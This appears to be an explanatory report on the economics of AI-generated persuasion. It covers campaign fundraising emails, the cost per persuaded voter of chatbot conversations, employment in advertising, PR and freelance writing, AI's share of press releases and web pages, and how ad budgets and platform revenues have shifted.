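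An earlier test by the same group produced much bigger figures. On July 26, 2023, the group sent two versions of an email for 16 campaigns, one written by people alone and one with help from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. That autumn it sent 25 more pairs for four Virginia House campaigns, with ChatGPT in place of Bard. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) reported that the emails written with Bard raised 3.5 times as much per work hour as the human ones, and those written with ChatGPT 4.4 times as much. Dollars per hour can rise because an email raises more money or because it takes less time. If both versions had raised the same amount, the ratios would mean 71 and 77 percent less work, about twice the later saving.

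Local newsrooms that used AI for their year-end fundraising also reported saving time. In BlueLena's *How AI Helped Local Newsrooms Save Time and Drive Results* (2025), a former staff member at one of them says editing a draft is almost always better than facing a blank screen. One publisher gained roughly four times as many new subscriptions in December 2024 as in December 2023. There was no comparison group, so the increase could have other causes, such as the election.

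### What people still have to check

A person reviewed and edited every AI-aided email in the 2023 test. In Campaigns & Elections' *AI's Power For '24 Mayhem Might Just Be In Text, Not Video*, Jessica Alter, a co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, compared AI to a very good intern and added that "you still check your intern's work". Fiona Cahill, a Democratic fundraiser, said in Campaigns & Elections' *Don't Worry Donors, Fundraising Email Remains a Human Pursuit* that AI "sometimes makes things up that didn't happen". Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a campaign is still responsible for any false claim it sends.

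Political consultants surveyed by their association, the AAPC (2025), were using AI for drafts, visuals and voiceovers, mostly to save time. Their worries included accuracy, misuse and data ownership. According to Schneier on Security, most of the association's member firms already use AI regularly.

Checking takes more time as the number of versions grows. Reading three hundred AI-written appeals at two minutes each takes ten hours, longer than the six hours the writer in the table spent on one email. Ads also need other approvals. Ju and Aral removed eight ads that might have broken moderation rules before choosing which ones to run on X. Some places require campaigns to disclose AI-generated images and video, which adds a step that a filmed ad doesn't need. A campaign can skip much of this work by letting AI text voters without review, but it then accepts the risk of sending unchecked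 messages.

### The price of model output

The model's own output is already cheap and is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks, and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

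The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a fundraising appeal. The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to write a decent appeal for some time, so the slower rate is probably closer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

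The exact rate at which model prices fall hardly matters for persuasion. Once a model can write an email for a cent, a 13-fold price cut saves less than a cent. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute, so even one minute of checking costs far more than the text.

### The cost of persuading one voter

AI replaces the most human time in conversation, and one study has estimated what it costs to change a mind that way. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in survey experiments that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose about 13 points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. The researchers then estimated the cost of getting each message in front of voters outside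 a survey.

Each chat cost about 5 cents to run, but finding someone to chat with cost far more. Facebook and Instagram ads costing $199.74 recruited people for 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the model. Offering a $1 payment lowered that to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39. If each conversation adds 5 percentage points of lasting support, as in the survey, twenty conversations gain one supporter, at a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, though no one observed how people voted.

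For comparison, they priced a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. Survey participants had to watch the video and pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. At 5 cents per view, that makes $100 per persuaded voter. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and the ranking depends on that choice:

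| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per contact | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | If both keep 14% of the survey effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid ad invitation | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through an ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |

The last column probably underrates the chatbot, since someone who chooses to chat is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But the video needs to keep only a little over 2 percent of its survey effect, far less than 14 percent, to be cheaper than every chatbot option as published. The estimate of 5 cents per view came from campaign professionals, while Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would put the video at $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1 percent assumption.

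Even a free model would lower the chatbot's cost only from $74 to $73. The canvasser in the earlier example costs $4 per conversation, about the same as the unpaid ad invitation, because the chatbot saves the cost of talking but adds the cost of an ad to find each person.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73, or 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. The real numbers may be lower, because a university ran the ads and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors. Recruiting through Prolific would gain fewer supporters, about 5,500 even if a campaign talked to all of the site's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States.

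## What has happened to jobs in copywriting, advertising and public relations?

US advertising and public relations firms have lost about 5 percent of their jobs since early 2023. AI may be one cause, but most of the loss came before August 2025, and a merger, high interest rates and clients doing their own marketing could also explain it. The evidence that AI has reduced work is stronger in freelance writing, where clients posted far fewer jobs within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

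### Payrolls at agencies

Every month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they have on their payrolls. According to its *Employment Situation* (2026), employment in advertising, public relations and related services fell from 482,900 in August 2025 to 476,000 in August 2026, a loss of 6,900 jobs or 1.4 percent. In its report for October, the BLS raised the August 2026 figure to 476,700 and put October at 478,200, which was 1,500 more than in August but 2,900, or 0.6 percent, fewer than a year earlier.

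Ad agencies account for about 45 percent of the jobs in the category, according to an Ad Age report quoted in *Adland Job Market Gains Feel Shifty* (2025), a post on the industry blog MultiCultClassics. The rest are in PR agencies and in businesses such as media buying, billboards and direct mail, where many people never write any copy.

Employment in advertising and PR had stopped growing long before language models. A related BLS series in FRED (2025), the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, includes some self-employed people and starts at 424,600 jobs in 1987. Payroll employment reached a record 503,700 in October 2000, during the dot-com boom, and its next peak was 502,900 in January 2023. Advertising and PR firms had no net job growth between those peaks, while the US economy added more than 20 million jobs.

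### Why the August 2025 figure fell by 13,000

BLS first estimated 495,900 jobs for August 2025 and later revised the figure to 482,900. The difference of 13,000 is a correction to the estimate, not a loss of jobs. The monthly figures come from a sample, and BLS revises each one twice over the following two months as more employers respond. Once a year it also makes a benchmark revision, which corrects the estimates against unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file.

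The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the estimate of total US employment for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent. Revisions over the previous ten years, whether up or down, averaged 0.2 percent. The announcement also lowered the August 2025 estimate for advertising by 2.6 percent, about five times the percentage cut to the national total.

Comparing the original 495,900 with the 476,000 for August 2026 gives a loss of 19,900 jobs, nearly three times the loss in the revised figures. Even the revised loss is uncertain, because the last revision was almost twice as large as the loss itself. The 2026 figures will be revised in the same way in February 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the correction for the whole economy at only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent, but the percentage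 correction for a single industry can be much larger.

The revision also changed the timing of the decline. In September 2025, Ad Age reported a fourth monthly gain in a row. According to the corrected figures, the industry had already lost about 20,000 jobs between January 2023 and August 2025, roughly 650 a month. It lost another 4,700 from August 2025 to October 2026, roughly 340 a month. The decline therefore slowed while AI models were getting much better at agency work. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the decline to have sped up. Another revision as large as the last one would reverse that conclusion.

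### Why marketing jobs can grow while agencies shrink

The trend looks positive in the yearly BLS survey of occupations. *Are Marketing Jobs Growing Faster*, a summary of that survey by the debt collection firm Kaplan Collection Agency, reports 1,766,220 marketing-related jobs in May 2025, about 74,000 (4.4 percent) more than in 2023. The group includes marketing managers, market research analysts, PR professionals and advertising managers. Core marketing roles grew 5.7 percent, while all US jobs grew about 2.4 percent.

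The payroll survey classifies workplaces and the occupational survey classifies workers, so a marketing manager at a bank counts as a banking employee in the payroll survey and as a marketing manager in the occupational survey. Since the whole advertising and PR industry has fewer than half a million jobs, at least 70 percent of marketing jobs must be in other industries. Computer systems design employs more marketing managers than any other industry, according to Data USA's *Marketing managers*.

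If a shoe company drops its ad agency and hires the agency's copywriter, the advertising industry loses a job although the same person is doing the same work. In surveys by the Association of National Advertisers, the share of members with an in-house agency rose from 42 percent in 2008 to 78 percent in 2018 and 82 percent in 2023. Nearly all of that increase came before ChatGPT. AI could speed up this shift by letting a small marketing department do work that used to require an agency. In that case, the move in-house would be one of the ways AI reduces agency employment rather than a competing explanation.

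BLS classifies advertising copywriters under writers and authors, not under marketing, so growth among marketing managers and analysts is weak evidence about employment among the people who write the ads. If a company cut its writers and hired a manager to supervise the AI, marketing employment would rise. Each edition of the BLS occupational survey also pools three years of responses, so the 2025 figures include answers from late 2022. BLS cautions against using the survey to track change over time.

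Growth in a single occupation can also be too small to measure. Data USA estimates that the number of marketing managers rose 3.8 percent in a year, to about 605,000 in 2024, but the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so the true change may have been zero.

Everything-PR News' *What PR Practitioners Actually Make* (2026) gives two BLS figures for the current number of PR specialists, 278,400 and about 314,500. The larger one comes from BLS's employment projections, which include the self-employed. BLS expects it to grow 2 percent, or about 6,300 jobs, from 2025 to 2035. This forecast is not evidence of what AI has done to PR jobs so far.

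### Other causes of the agency decline

The most obvious explanation for the job losses other than AI is the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest advertising groups. EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026) reports that they cut more than 8,000 jobs before combining and expect to cut another 15,000 by mid-2028. Both groups operated worldwide, and EMARKETER doesn't say how many of the jobs were in the United States. If half were, the first round of cuts eliminated about 4,000 US jobs, more than half the number the industry lost in the year to August 2026.

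Subtracting the 4,000 from the 6,900 would be wrong, though, because some of the cuts probably came before August 2025, and some of the people who lost their jobs will have found work at other agencies. But the planned cuts are large enough to keep the industry's employment falling until 2028 even if AI replaces nobody. The merger and AI also aren't entirely separate causes, since agencies have more reason to merge if they expect AI to shrink the work that clients pay for.

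Companies' explanations for layoffs don't establish whether AI caused them. WPP, another advertising group, plans to cut hundreds of jobs while it reorganizes around data and AI, according to EMARKETER. A company that is losing clients has good reason to describe its layoffs as an AI strategy. EMARKETER put AI in its headline but says the effect on advertising jobs isn't yet clear.

Interest rates are harder to rule out because the timing is close. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023. Advertising employment peaked in January 2023, ten months after the first increase and two months after ChatGPT came out. Few agencies can have replaced staff with a two-month-old chatbot, so the first part of the decline probably had another cause. Higher rates are a plausible cause, since companies can cut advertising faster than rent or equipment.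 The end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, which had brought the industry almost back to its record, is another. Hiring is weak outside advertising too. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

If AI were driving employment across industries, those that mostly produce text should be doing worse than the others. The BLS report for October doesn't show that:

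| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized design services | 147,300 | 151,300 | +2.7% |
| Management, scientific and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| All US payroll jobs | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6% |
| Advertising, PR and related services | 481,100 | 478,200 | −0.6% |
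| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Publishing | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| Business support services | 643,400 | 622,100 | −3.3% |
| Telecommunications | 594,100 | 559,100 | −5.9% |

Lawyers and consultants write a lot, but their industries grew. Design firms also grew, even though AI can make images. Telecommunications, where much of the work is running networks, lost jobs about ten times as fast as advertising. Business support services include call centers and telemarketers, whose work AI can do, but also debt collectors and credit bureaus.

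None of this rules out an effect of AI on agencies. Legal work may have grown for reasons that hid the effect of AI, and demand for legal work may respond more to lower prices. Every industry in the table faced AI, high interest rates and its own problems in the same year. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need to compare two groups of workers who faced the same conditions otherwise but differed in how much of their work AI could do.

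### Freelance writing before and after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms let researchers compare demand for writers with demand for other freelancers before and after ChatGPT, because clients post short jobs there in writing, design, programming and many other fields. Neither BLS survey covers most of these workers, because both leave out the self-employed.

Suppose that writing posts on a platform fall from 1,000 a month to 720, while posts for work that a chatbot can't do fall from 1,000 to 900. Writing posts fell 28 percent, but the whole platform was shrinking. If writing would otherwise have followed the other category, there would have been 900 writing posts, so ChatGPT's effect is the drop from 900 to 720, or 20 percent. The method depends on this assumption, so researchers check that the two categories moved together before ChatGPT.

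In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analysed more than a million job posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for jobs that AI could easily automate, mainly writing and coding, had fallen 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for writing jobs fell most, by about 30 percent. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after AI image generators came out.

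The image result makes other explanations less likely. A general cut in freelance budgets, for example, would not explain why image work fell after image generators appeared and writing work fell after a chatbot did.

Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining jobs were more complex and paid more, but not enough to make up for the lost ones. With 30 percent fewer posts, pay per job would have had to rise 43 percent to keep total pay the same, and it rose far less. Writing had become much cheaper, but clients did not order enough extra work from freelancers to make up for the time saved, so the elasticity condition failed in this market.

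Other studies agree on the direction but not on the size. Teutloff, Einsiedler, Kässi and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted about three million freelance job posts by skill. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend, and short jobs of one to three weeks fell most. Demand for machine learning programmers rose 24 percent. Total freelance demand could therefore stay steady while copywriters lost work, and few copywriters can switch to machine learning.

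The smallest estimate comes from Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. They followed individual freelancers on Upwork and found that those in writing-related services got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned about 5 percent less. Part of the gap between 2 percent and 30 percent arises because this study measured how much work existing freelancers got, while the other measured how many jobs clients posted. If posts fall and some freelancers give up, those who stay can keep most of their work.

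These studies mostly cover the first year of ChatGPT, when its writing was much worse than what models produce now, so the effect today is probably larger. They also describe buyers such as a shop owner who needs a product description and can accept a decent draft from a chatbot. The results may not carry over to agencies, since an agency working for a drug company, for example, has to satisfy lawyers.

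The freelance studies measure only paid work, so they are evidence of displacement but can't show whether the number of messages also grew. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer $50 for a product description may now write one, or twenty, with a chatbot.

### Young workers and entry-level jobs

Agencies traditionally give first drafts to junior staff, and AI is better at first drafts than at other agency work. Kaplan Collection Agency reports that 57 percent of agencies are slowing entry-level hiring because of AI, while demand for senior and technical staff is rising. EMARKETER also considers entry-level positions and internships especially at risk. These are agencies' and analysts' explanations for slow hiring, and they don't include a comparison with agencies that don't use AI.

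Payroll records provide better evidence, though they cover many occupations besides marketing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, describes a problem concentrated among young people.

The same team's earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a gap of 13 percent using records from ADP, the payroll company. It compared workers within the same firms. This matters for the dispute over agencies because the comparison removes the effect of a merger or interest rate increase that makes a company cut everyone equally. Companies could still have had a separate reason to stop hiring young people in the exposed jobs. Software companies, for example, hired too many young programmers during the pandemic. The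 gap remained when the researchers left out computer occupations. Pay changed much less than employment, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than paying them less.

The freelance results on experience show the opposite pattern. Hui and colleagues found that a strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best performers may even have lost more. This may be because freelance clients pay for a finished text, so an excellent writer loses the sale to a chatbot as easily as a beginner does. Employers also pay senior staff to know the client and catch mistakes, and that work grows when AI produces more drafts.

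Public relations employers still ask for writing. Everything-PR News' *PR Jobs and AI* (2026) looked at 50 US job postings in public relations and found that 47 mentioned writing, while only 12 named AI skills or duties. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that have disappeared, since an agency that gave its junior writer's work to a chatbot would not have posted an ad.

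## Are companies sending out more advertising, press releases and marketing copy?

By 2024, AI was writing or heavily rewriting between a sixth and a quarter of the text in corporate press releases, but that doesn't show that companies issued more of them. If a company that issues 100 releases a year has AI write 24 of them, AI has displaced human writing without adding any releases. If the company instead keeps its 100 human-written releases and adds 24 written by AI, it issues 24 percent more, even though AI's share is lower, at 19 percent. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of all releases before and after companies started using AI, and such counts are much scarcer than estimates of AI's share.

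### How much commercial text AI writes

The press release figures come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 537,413 releases from three distribution services between January 2022 and September 2024. The researchers compared how often words appear in text people wrote before ChatGPT and in text a GPT model generated, then found the mixture of the two that best matched all the releases from a given period. This avoids having to decide whether AI wrote any single release, which is hard to do reliably.

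On Newswire, AI's share of the text reached 24.3 percent in December 2023 and was still 23.8 percent in September 2024. On PR Newswire, which larger corporations tend to use, the share was 16.4 percent and 16.5 percent in the same two months.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and its error never exceeded 3.3 percentage points. Its estimates were always too high, however. It found 2 to 3 percent AI text where there was none, and about 18 percent where there was 15. Adjusting for this lowers the Newswire figure to about 21 percent and the PR Newswire figure to between 13 and 14. But the method also misses AI text that a person has heavily edited or that a newer model wrote more naturally, which pushes the estimates down. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest reading their results as a lower bound.

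The plateau in 2024 is hard to interpret because companies may have stopped adopting AI, or their AI text may have become harder to detect. Surveys don't settle which happened. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) measures how many people use AI, not how much text they write with it, so someone who asks a chatbot for one headline counts as much as someone who has it write everything.

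*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimates are based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and are corrected for the error rates of two AI detectors.

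These pages include those of universities and governments, but AI text is more common on .com sites. It is also more common on sites that few others link to, at 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most connected. The two least connected groups account for about four fifths of the increase, and they include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. Businesses that small probably seldom paid a copywriter, so much of their AI text is likely to be new or to replace the owner's own writing, and to put few people out of paid work.

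Among new English-language articles, by contrast, the share written by AI was roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026, according to the marketing firm Graphite, cited by Visokay and colleagues. Both results can be true because old human-written pages stay online, so AI's overall share can keep rising after its share of new pages levels off. Suppose a site has 1,000 human-written pages and adds 200 a year, half of them written by AI. AI's share of the site is 8 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and 19 percent after three.

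In that example, however, the share grows more slowly each year, whereas Visokay and colleagues found it growing faster. People may be publishing more new pages, which would be expansion. They may also be rewriting old pages with AI, or AI may be spreading faster on shop and company pages than in articles. We would need the number of pages published to choose between these explanations, and neither study reports it.

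AI text also seems to reach fewer people than its share of published text suggests. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that books with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of the titles in its sample but 12.1 percent of sales and a tenth of the best-selling 5 percent of titles. Books differ from advertising, but they are one of the few kinds of text where researchers can compare what people publish with what others choose to read.

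### Counting press releases

PR Newswire's survey came with an analysis of more than 300,000 releases that the company distributed over 12 months, but with no count from before ChatGPT for comparison. The 537,413 releases in the study by Liang and colleagues don't provide that comparison either, because they are a sample from three services, and the data for one of them, PRWeb, end in January 2024.

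PR Newswire's *State of the Press Release 2025* (2025) reports that releases about trade shows fell considerably in every region. Companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa sent out more releases about new products, while those in Asia and the Pacific sent out far fewer. If cheap writing were the main influence on how many releases companies issue, the numbers would probably have risen nearly everywhere.

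Cheaper writing gives little reason to expect a flood of paid press releases, because most of the cost is distribution. In the earlier example, a release cost $300 to write and $800 to put on a newswire. Halving the writing cost lowers the total by 14 percent, which would raise the number of releases by about 19 percent if the elasticity is 1.2. A weak economy could hide an increase of that size. Marketing emails and pitches to journalists cost almost nothing to deliver, so by the same reasoning they should grow far more. Comparing email providers' totals for the same senders before and after 2022 would be a good test.

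### More versions of each ad

The best evidence on whether AI leads companies to make more ads comes from an experiment at Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta's ad-buying software includes a tool that suggests variations on an ad's text, and an advertiser can run up to five versions at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one of two models for ten weeks in early 2024. Both models had learned to imitate good ads, and one had also learned from data on which past ads people clicked.

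Advertisers with the better model made 19.9 variations on average, about 18 percent more than the 16.8 the others made. They did not create more ads, and Facebook did not show their ads more often, but people clicked on the ads 6.7 percent more often. So these advertisers produced more messages without making more attempts to persuade people, and each attempt worked slightly better, at least as measured by clicks.

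Both groups had an AI tool, so the experiment can't show what happens when an advertiser starts using one. Ten weeks is also a short time for a company to change its budget. The researchers worked at Meta, and they used clicks as the outcome because purchases are too rare to measure precisely.

A company starting from scratch can increase its output much more. Perloff's *How Meta and Google Benefit From AI-Created Ads* describes an app studio called Sociaaal that went from 40 ads a month to 400 after it began using AI. If its budget had stayed the same, it would have spent a tenth as much on each ad, on average, and its audience as a whole would have seen a greater variety of ads but no more advertising than before.

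A company makes 400 ads to find the few that work, but it has to pay for the views needed to test them. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model predicts which drafts are promising before any of them run. In the main experiment, with 50 ads, AI had refined all six of the best performers, and the top one got 45.1 percent more engagement than the best ad written by a person. This supports Wojtowicz's idea that part of a copywriter's value lies in searching for the right message, and that AI can do some of the searching. It also suggests that most drafts will never reach an audience, so the number of ads made will tend to grow faster than the number seen.

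### More ads in front of each person

The number of advertisers using Meta's AI tools to create ads doubled in a year, from 4 million to 8 million, according to PPC Land (2026). PPC Land also reported that by the third quarter of 2025, advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through tools that use AI from start to finish, or roughly 30 percent of Meta's revenue at the time. These figures measure the use of AI, as does the AI share of press releases. Many of these advertisers were already on Facebook and would otherwise have written their own text.

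Meta also reports how many ads it shows, which is as close as any large company comes to publishing a count of persuasion attempts. Meta (2026) reports that it showed 14 percent more ads in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its daily users grew by only 3 percent, so the average user saw about 11 percent more ads, a large increase for a single year.

AI may have increased the number of ads people see mostly by keeping them on apps longer, and cheaper ad copy probably isn't the main cause. Meta decides how many ads to put in a feed, and it can show more when people spend longer on its apps. The advertising analyst Brian Wieser, quoted in Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026), credits AI-powered recommendations with increasing the time people spend on such platforms.

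The price of showing an ad also rose. Advertisers paid Meta 12 percent more per ad in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. In the third quarter of 2025, the price rose 13 percent in the United States and Canada, where the number of ads shown rose 8 percent. Making a message has become much cheaper for Facebook advertisers, but delivering it has become more expensive. Since delivery is most of the cost, the total cost of an attempt at persuasion may well have risen.

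### A century of stable budgets

Radio, television and the internet did not lastingly raise advertising's share of the US economy. Purple Motes' *the effects of new advertising media* puts advertising at 2.5 percent of GDP in both 1919 and 2000 and 2.0 percent in 2007, with cycles but no trend. Between 1919 and 2007, the share of advertising spending that went to newspapers and periodicals fell from 60 to 21 percent, while the share that went to radio, television and the internet rose from zero to 40 percent.

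Large companies' advertising budgets also barely changed as a share of sales. Ninety national advertisers spent an average of 5.2 percent of their sales on advertising around 1917, and 50 leading advertisers spent 5.9 percent in 2002. Companies may set ad budgets as a percentage of sales out of habit. The contest model, in which cheaper messages leave total spending unchanged, is another possible explanation. Under either explanation, AI would leave that share about where it was.

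Advertising's "stable" share of the economy has included some large swings. *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy* (Silk and Berndt, 2020) compares four sets of spending data that together cover 1960 to 2018. In the two longest, advertising peaked at 2.3 to 2.4 percent of GDP in 2000 and then fell below 2 percent. The paper also cites an older estimate by the economist Myers, in which advertising fell from more than 4 percent of national income in the 1920s to 1.5 percent in 1945, then recovered to just under 3 percent by 1957.

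The fall after 2000 came during the rise of online advertising, which was much cheaper to target. Todd Juenger, an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *U.S. Advertising As Percentage Of GDP Slows*, suggested that the internet may have let marketers cut waste. If so, a technology that makes persuasion more efficient can reduce spending on it. AI could do the same if companies use better ads to reach their sales targets with smaller budgets.

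Even when advertising spending stays a constant share of GDP, the number of ads people see can change, because it also depends on prices. Myers calculated in 1958 that advertisers were buying at least two and a half times as much exposure as in 1929, partly because media had become more efficient. After the early 1980s, however, the McCann Erickson agency's index of the cost of reaching an audience rose much faster than prices in general, and by 2006 advertising was almost 70 percent more expensive in real terms. At that price, the same share of GDP buys about 40 percent less exposure per dollar of GDP.

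Silk and Berndt found no public data on digital ad prices before 2010, so nobody can do this calculation properly for the internet's first decade and a half. The government's index still splits digital ads across several categories. The number of online ads surely multiplied in those years, but nobody has measured whether people received more persuasion for the money.

### Is 2026 an exception?

By one measure, global advertising has now broken with the pattern. WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the ad group WPP, reports in *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) that ad revenue has reached its highest share of world GDP since the company's records began in 1999, passing the peak of 2000. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has predicted that AI will raise advertising's share of GDP. Younger, in *Zuck Says AI Will Make Advertising So Good*, contrasts that prediction with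 a century in which the share stayed consistent.

Forecasters agree that 2026 is a strong year for advertising but disagree about how strong. WPP Media predicted in December 2025 that global advertising spending would grow 7.1 percent, and raised its forecast to 8.9 percent in June 2026. By December it expected 11 percent, as did the consultancy Madison and Wall, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). The research company WARC forecast growth of 11.9 percent, to a total of $1.34 trillion, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Dentsu forecast only 5.0 percent in May, in its *Global Ad Spend Forecasts* (2026).

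Estimates of total advertising revenue can change by as much as a year's growth. In mid-2025, WPP Media put that year's revenue at $1.08 trillion, but its 2026 forecast implies that the 2025 figure was about $1.2 trillion. A revision of about a tenth within a year makes the claim that advertising has reached a record share of GDP less convincing.

In September, the average forecast for US advertising growth was 10.3 percent, according to MediaPost's *U.S. Ad Composite Moves To +10.3% On Winterberry Upgrade* (2026). Some of that growth comes from midterm election advertising. Without it, WPP Media expected 11.9 percent, MediaNews4U (2026) reported, and Madison and Wall expected 8.1 percent, according to MediaPost's *U.S. Ad Composite Rises On Bullish Update From Madison & Wall* (2026). But a monthly tracker showed the US market growing only 0.7 percent in August, after two months of growth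 during the World Cup, according to MediaPost's *Ad Market Resumes Tepid Growth In August* (2026).

Even a strong 2026 would leave US advertising spending below its old peak as a share of GDP. WARC expects advertisers to spend $1,395 per American this year, or about 1.5 percent of GDP per person, which is a little over $90,000. In 2000 the share was more than 2 percent. The two percentages come from sources that define advertising differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

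The global rise has several causes besides cheaper messages. AI companies are buying a lot of advertising, and WARC expects technology and electronics to be the fastest-growing category, up 20.7 percent. WPP Media points to Asian companies looking for customers abroad while demand at home is weak. Retail media, the ads that stores such as Amazon sell on their own sites, will bring in $202 billion. Companies probably used to spend some of that money on shelf space and in-store promotions, which advertising totals generally leave out.

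Ad spending also depends on the economy. Silk and Berndt estimated that since the late 1990s, US ad spending has moved by about 1.9 percent for every 1 percent change in GDP before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, GDP growth of 5 percent would raise ad spending by 9.5 percent even without AI. The relationship describes booms and recessions better than decades, since advertising's share of GDP fell after 2000 when this rate would have made it rise.

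Cheaper production plays some part. Axios reports that AI is making it easier for startups and foreign firms to enter new markets, and that established brands are advertising more to keep up with them. This fits the entry model, which predicts many more advertisers and slightly higher total spending. The number of advertisers using Meta's AI tools doubled, but this doesn't test the prediction because the figure includes existing advertisers who switched tools as well as new ones.

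### Who gets the savings?

If companies run ten times as many ads on the same total budget, they spend on average a tenth as much on each one. That doesn't make advertising cheaper for them, because most of the money pays for views, which platforms sell by auction.

A hypothetical company spends $1 million a year on advertising, split in the proportions that the World Federation of Advertisers and R3 reported. AI then cuts its production costs by 90 percent.

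| | Before AI | Company keeps the savings | Company buys more media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $150,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Agency fees | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Media | $700,000 | $700,000 | $835,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $865,000 | $1,000,000 |

If only this company spends its savings on media, it gets 19 percent more views. If every advertiser does the same and the platforms have no more space to sell, the price of a view rises 19 percent and no advertiser gets more views. All the money that used to pay writers, designers and film crews then goes to the platforms. If the platforms add 14 percent more space, as Meta did, people see 14 percent more ads and the price of a view rises about 5 percent.

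The data fit the right-hand column better than the middle one. Advertisers as a whole are not cutting their budgets, and the largest platforms are taking a growing share of the money. Meta, Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, now collect 57.6 percent of ad revenue outside China, up from 43.8 percent five years ago, according to Axios. If that market grew by half over that period, the three companies took about 85 percent of the growth. Much of their gain came from newspapers and television and began long before ChatGPT, so AI can account for only part of it.

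Advertising agencies are losing revenue. WPP expected its revenue to fall by a mid to high single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, while its media arm was forecasting one of the best years on record for advertising. *WPP unveils return-to-growth plan*, from interactive investor, reports that the company aims to cut £500 million in costs by 2028.

Silk and Berndt compared the revenue of US agencies and other marketing services with that of the media that carry the ads. The services earned about 40 cents for every dollar the media earned in 2001, and 57 cents in 2018. If AI is moving money from the people who make messages to the companies that deliver them, this ratio should now be falling. It would be a better test than WPP's results, because WPP may be losing clients to other agencies. But the ratio could also fall because companies are doing more of this work in-house.

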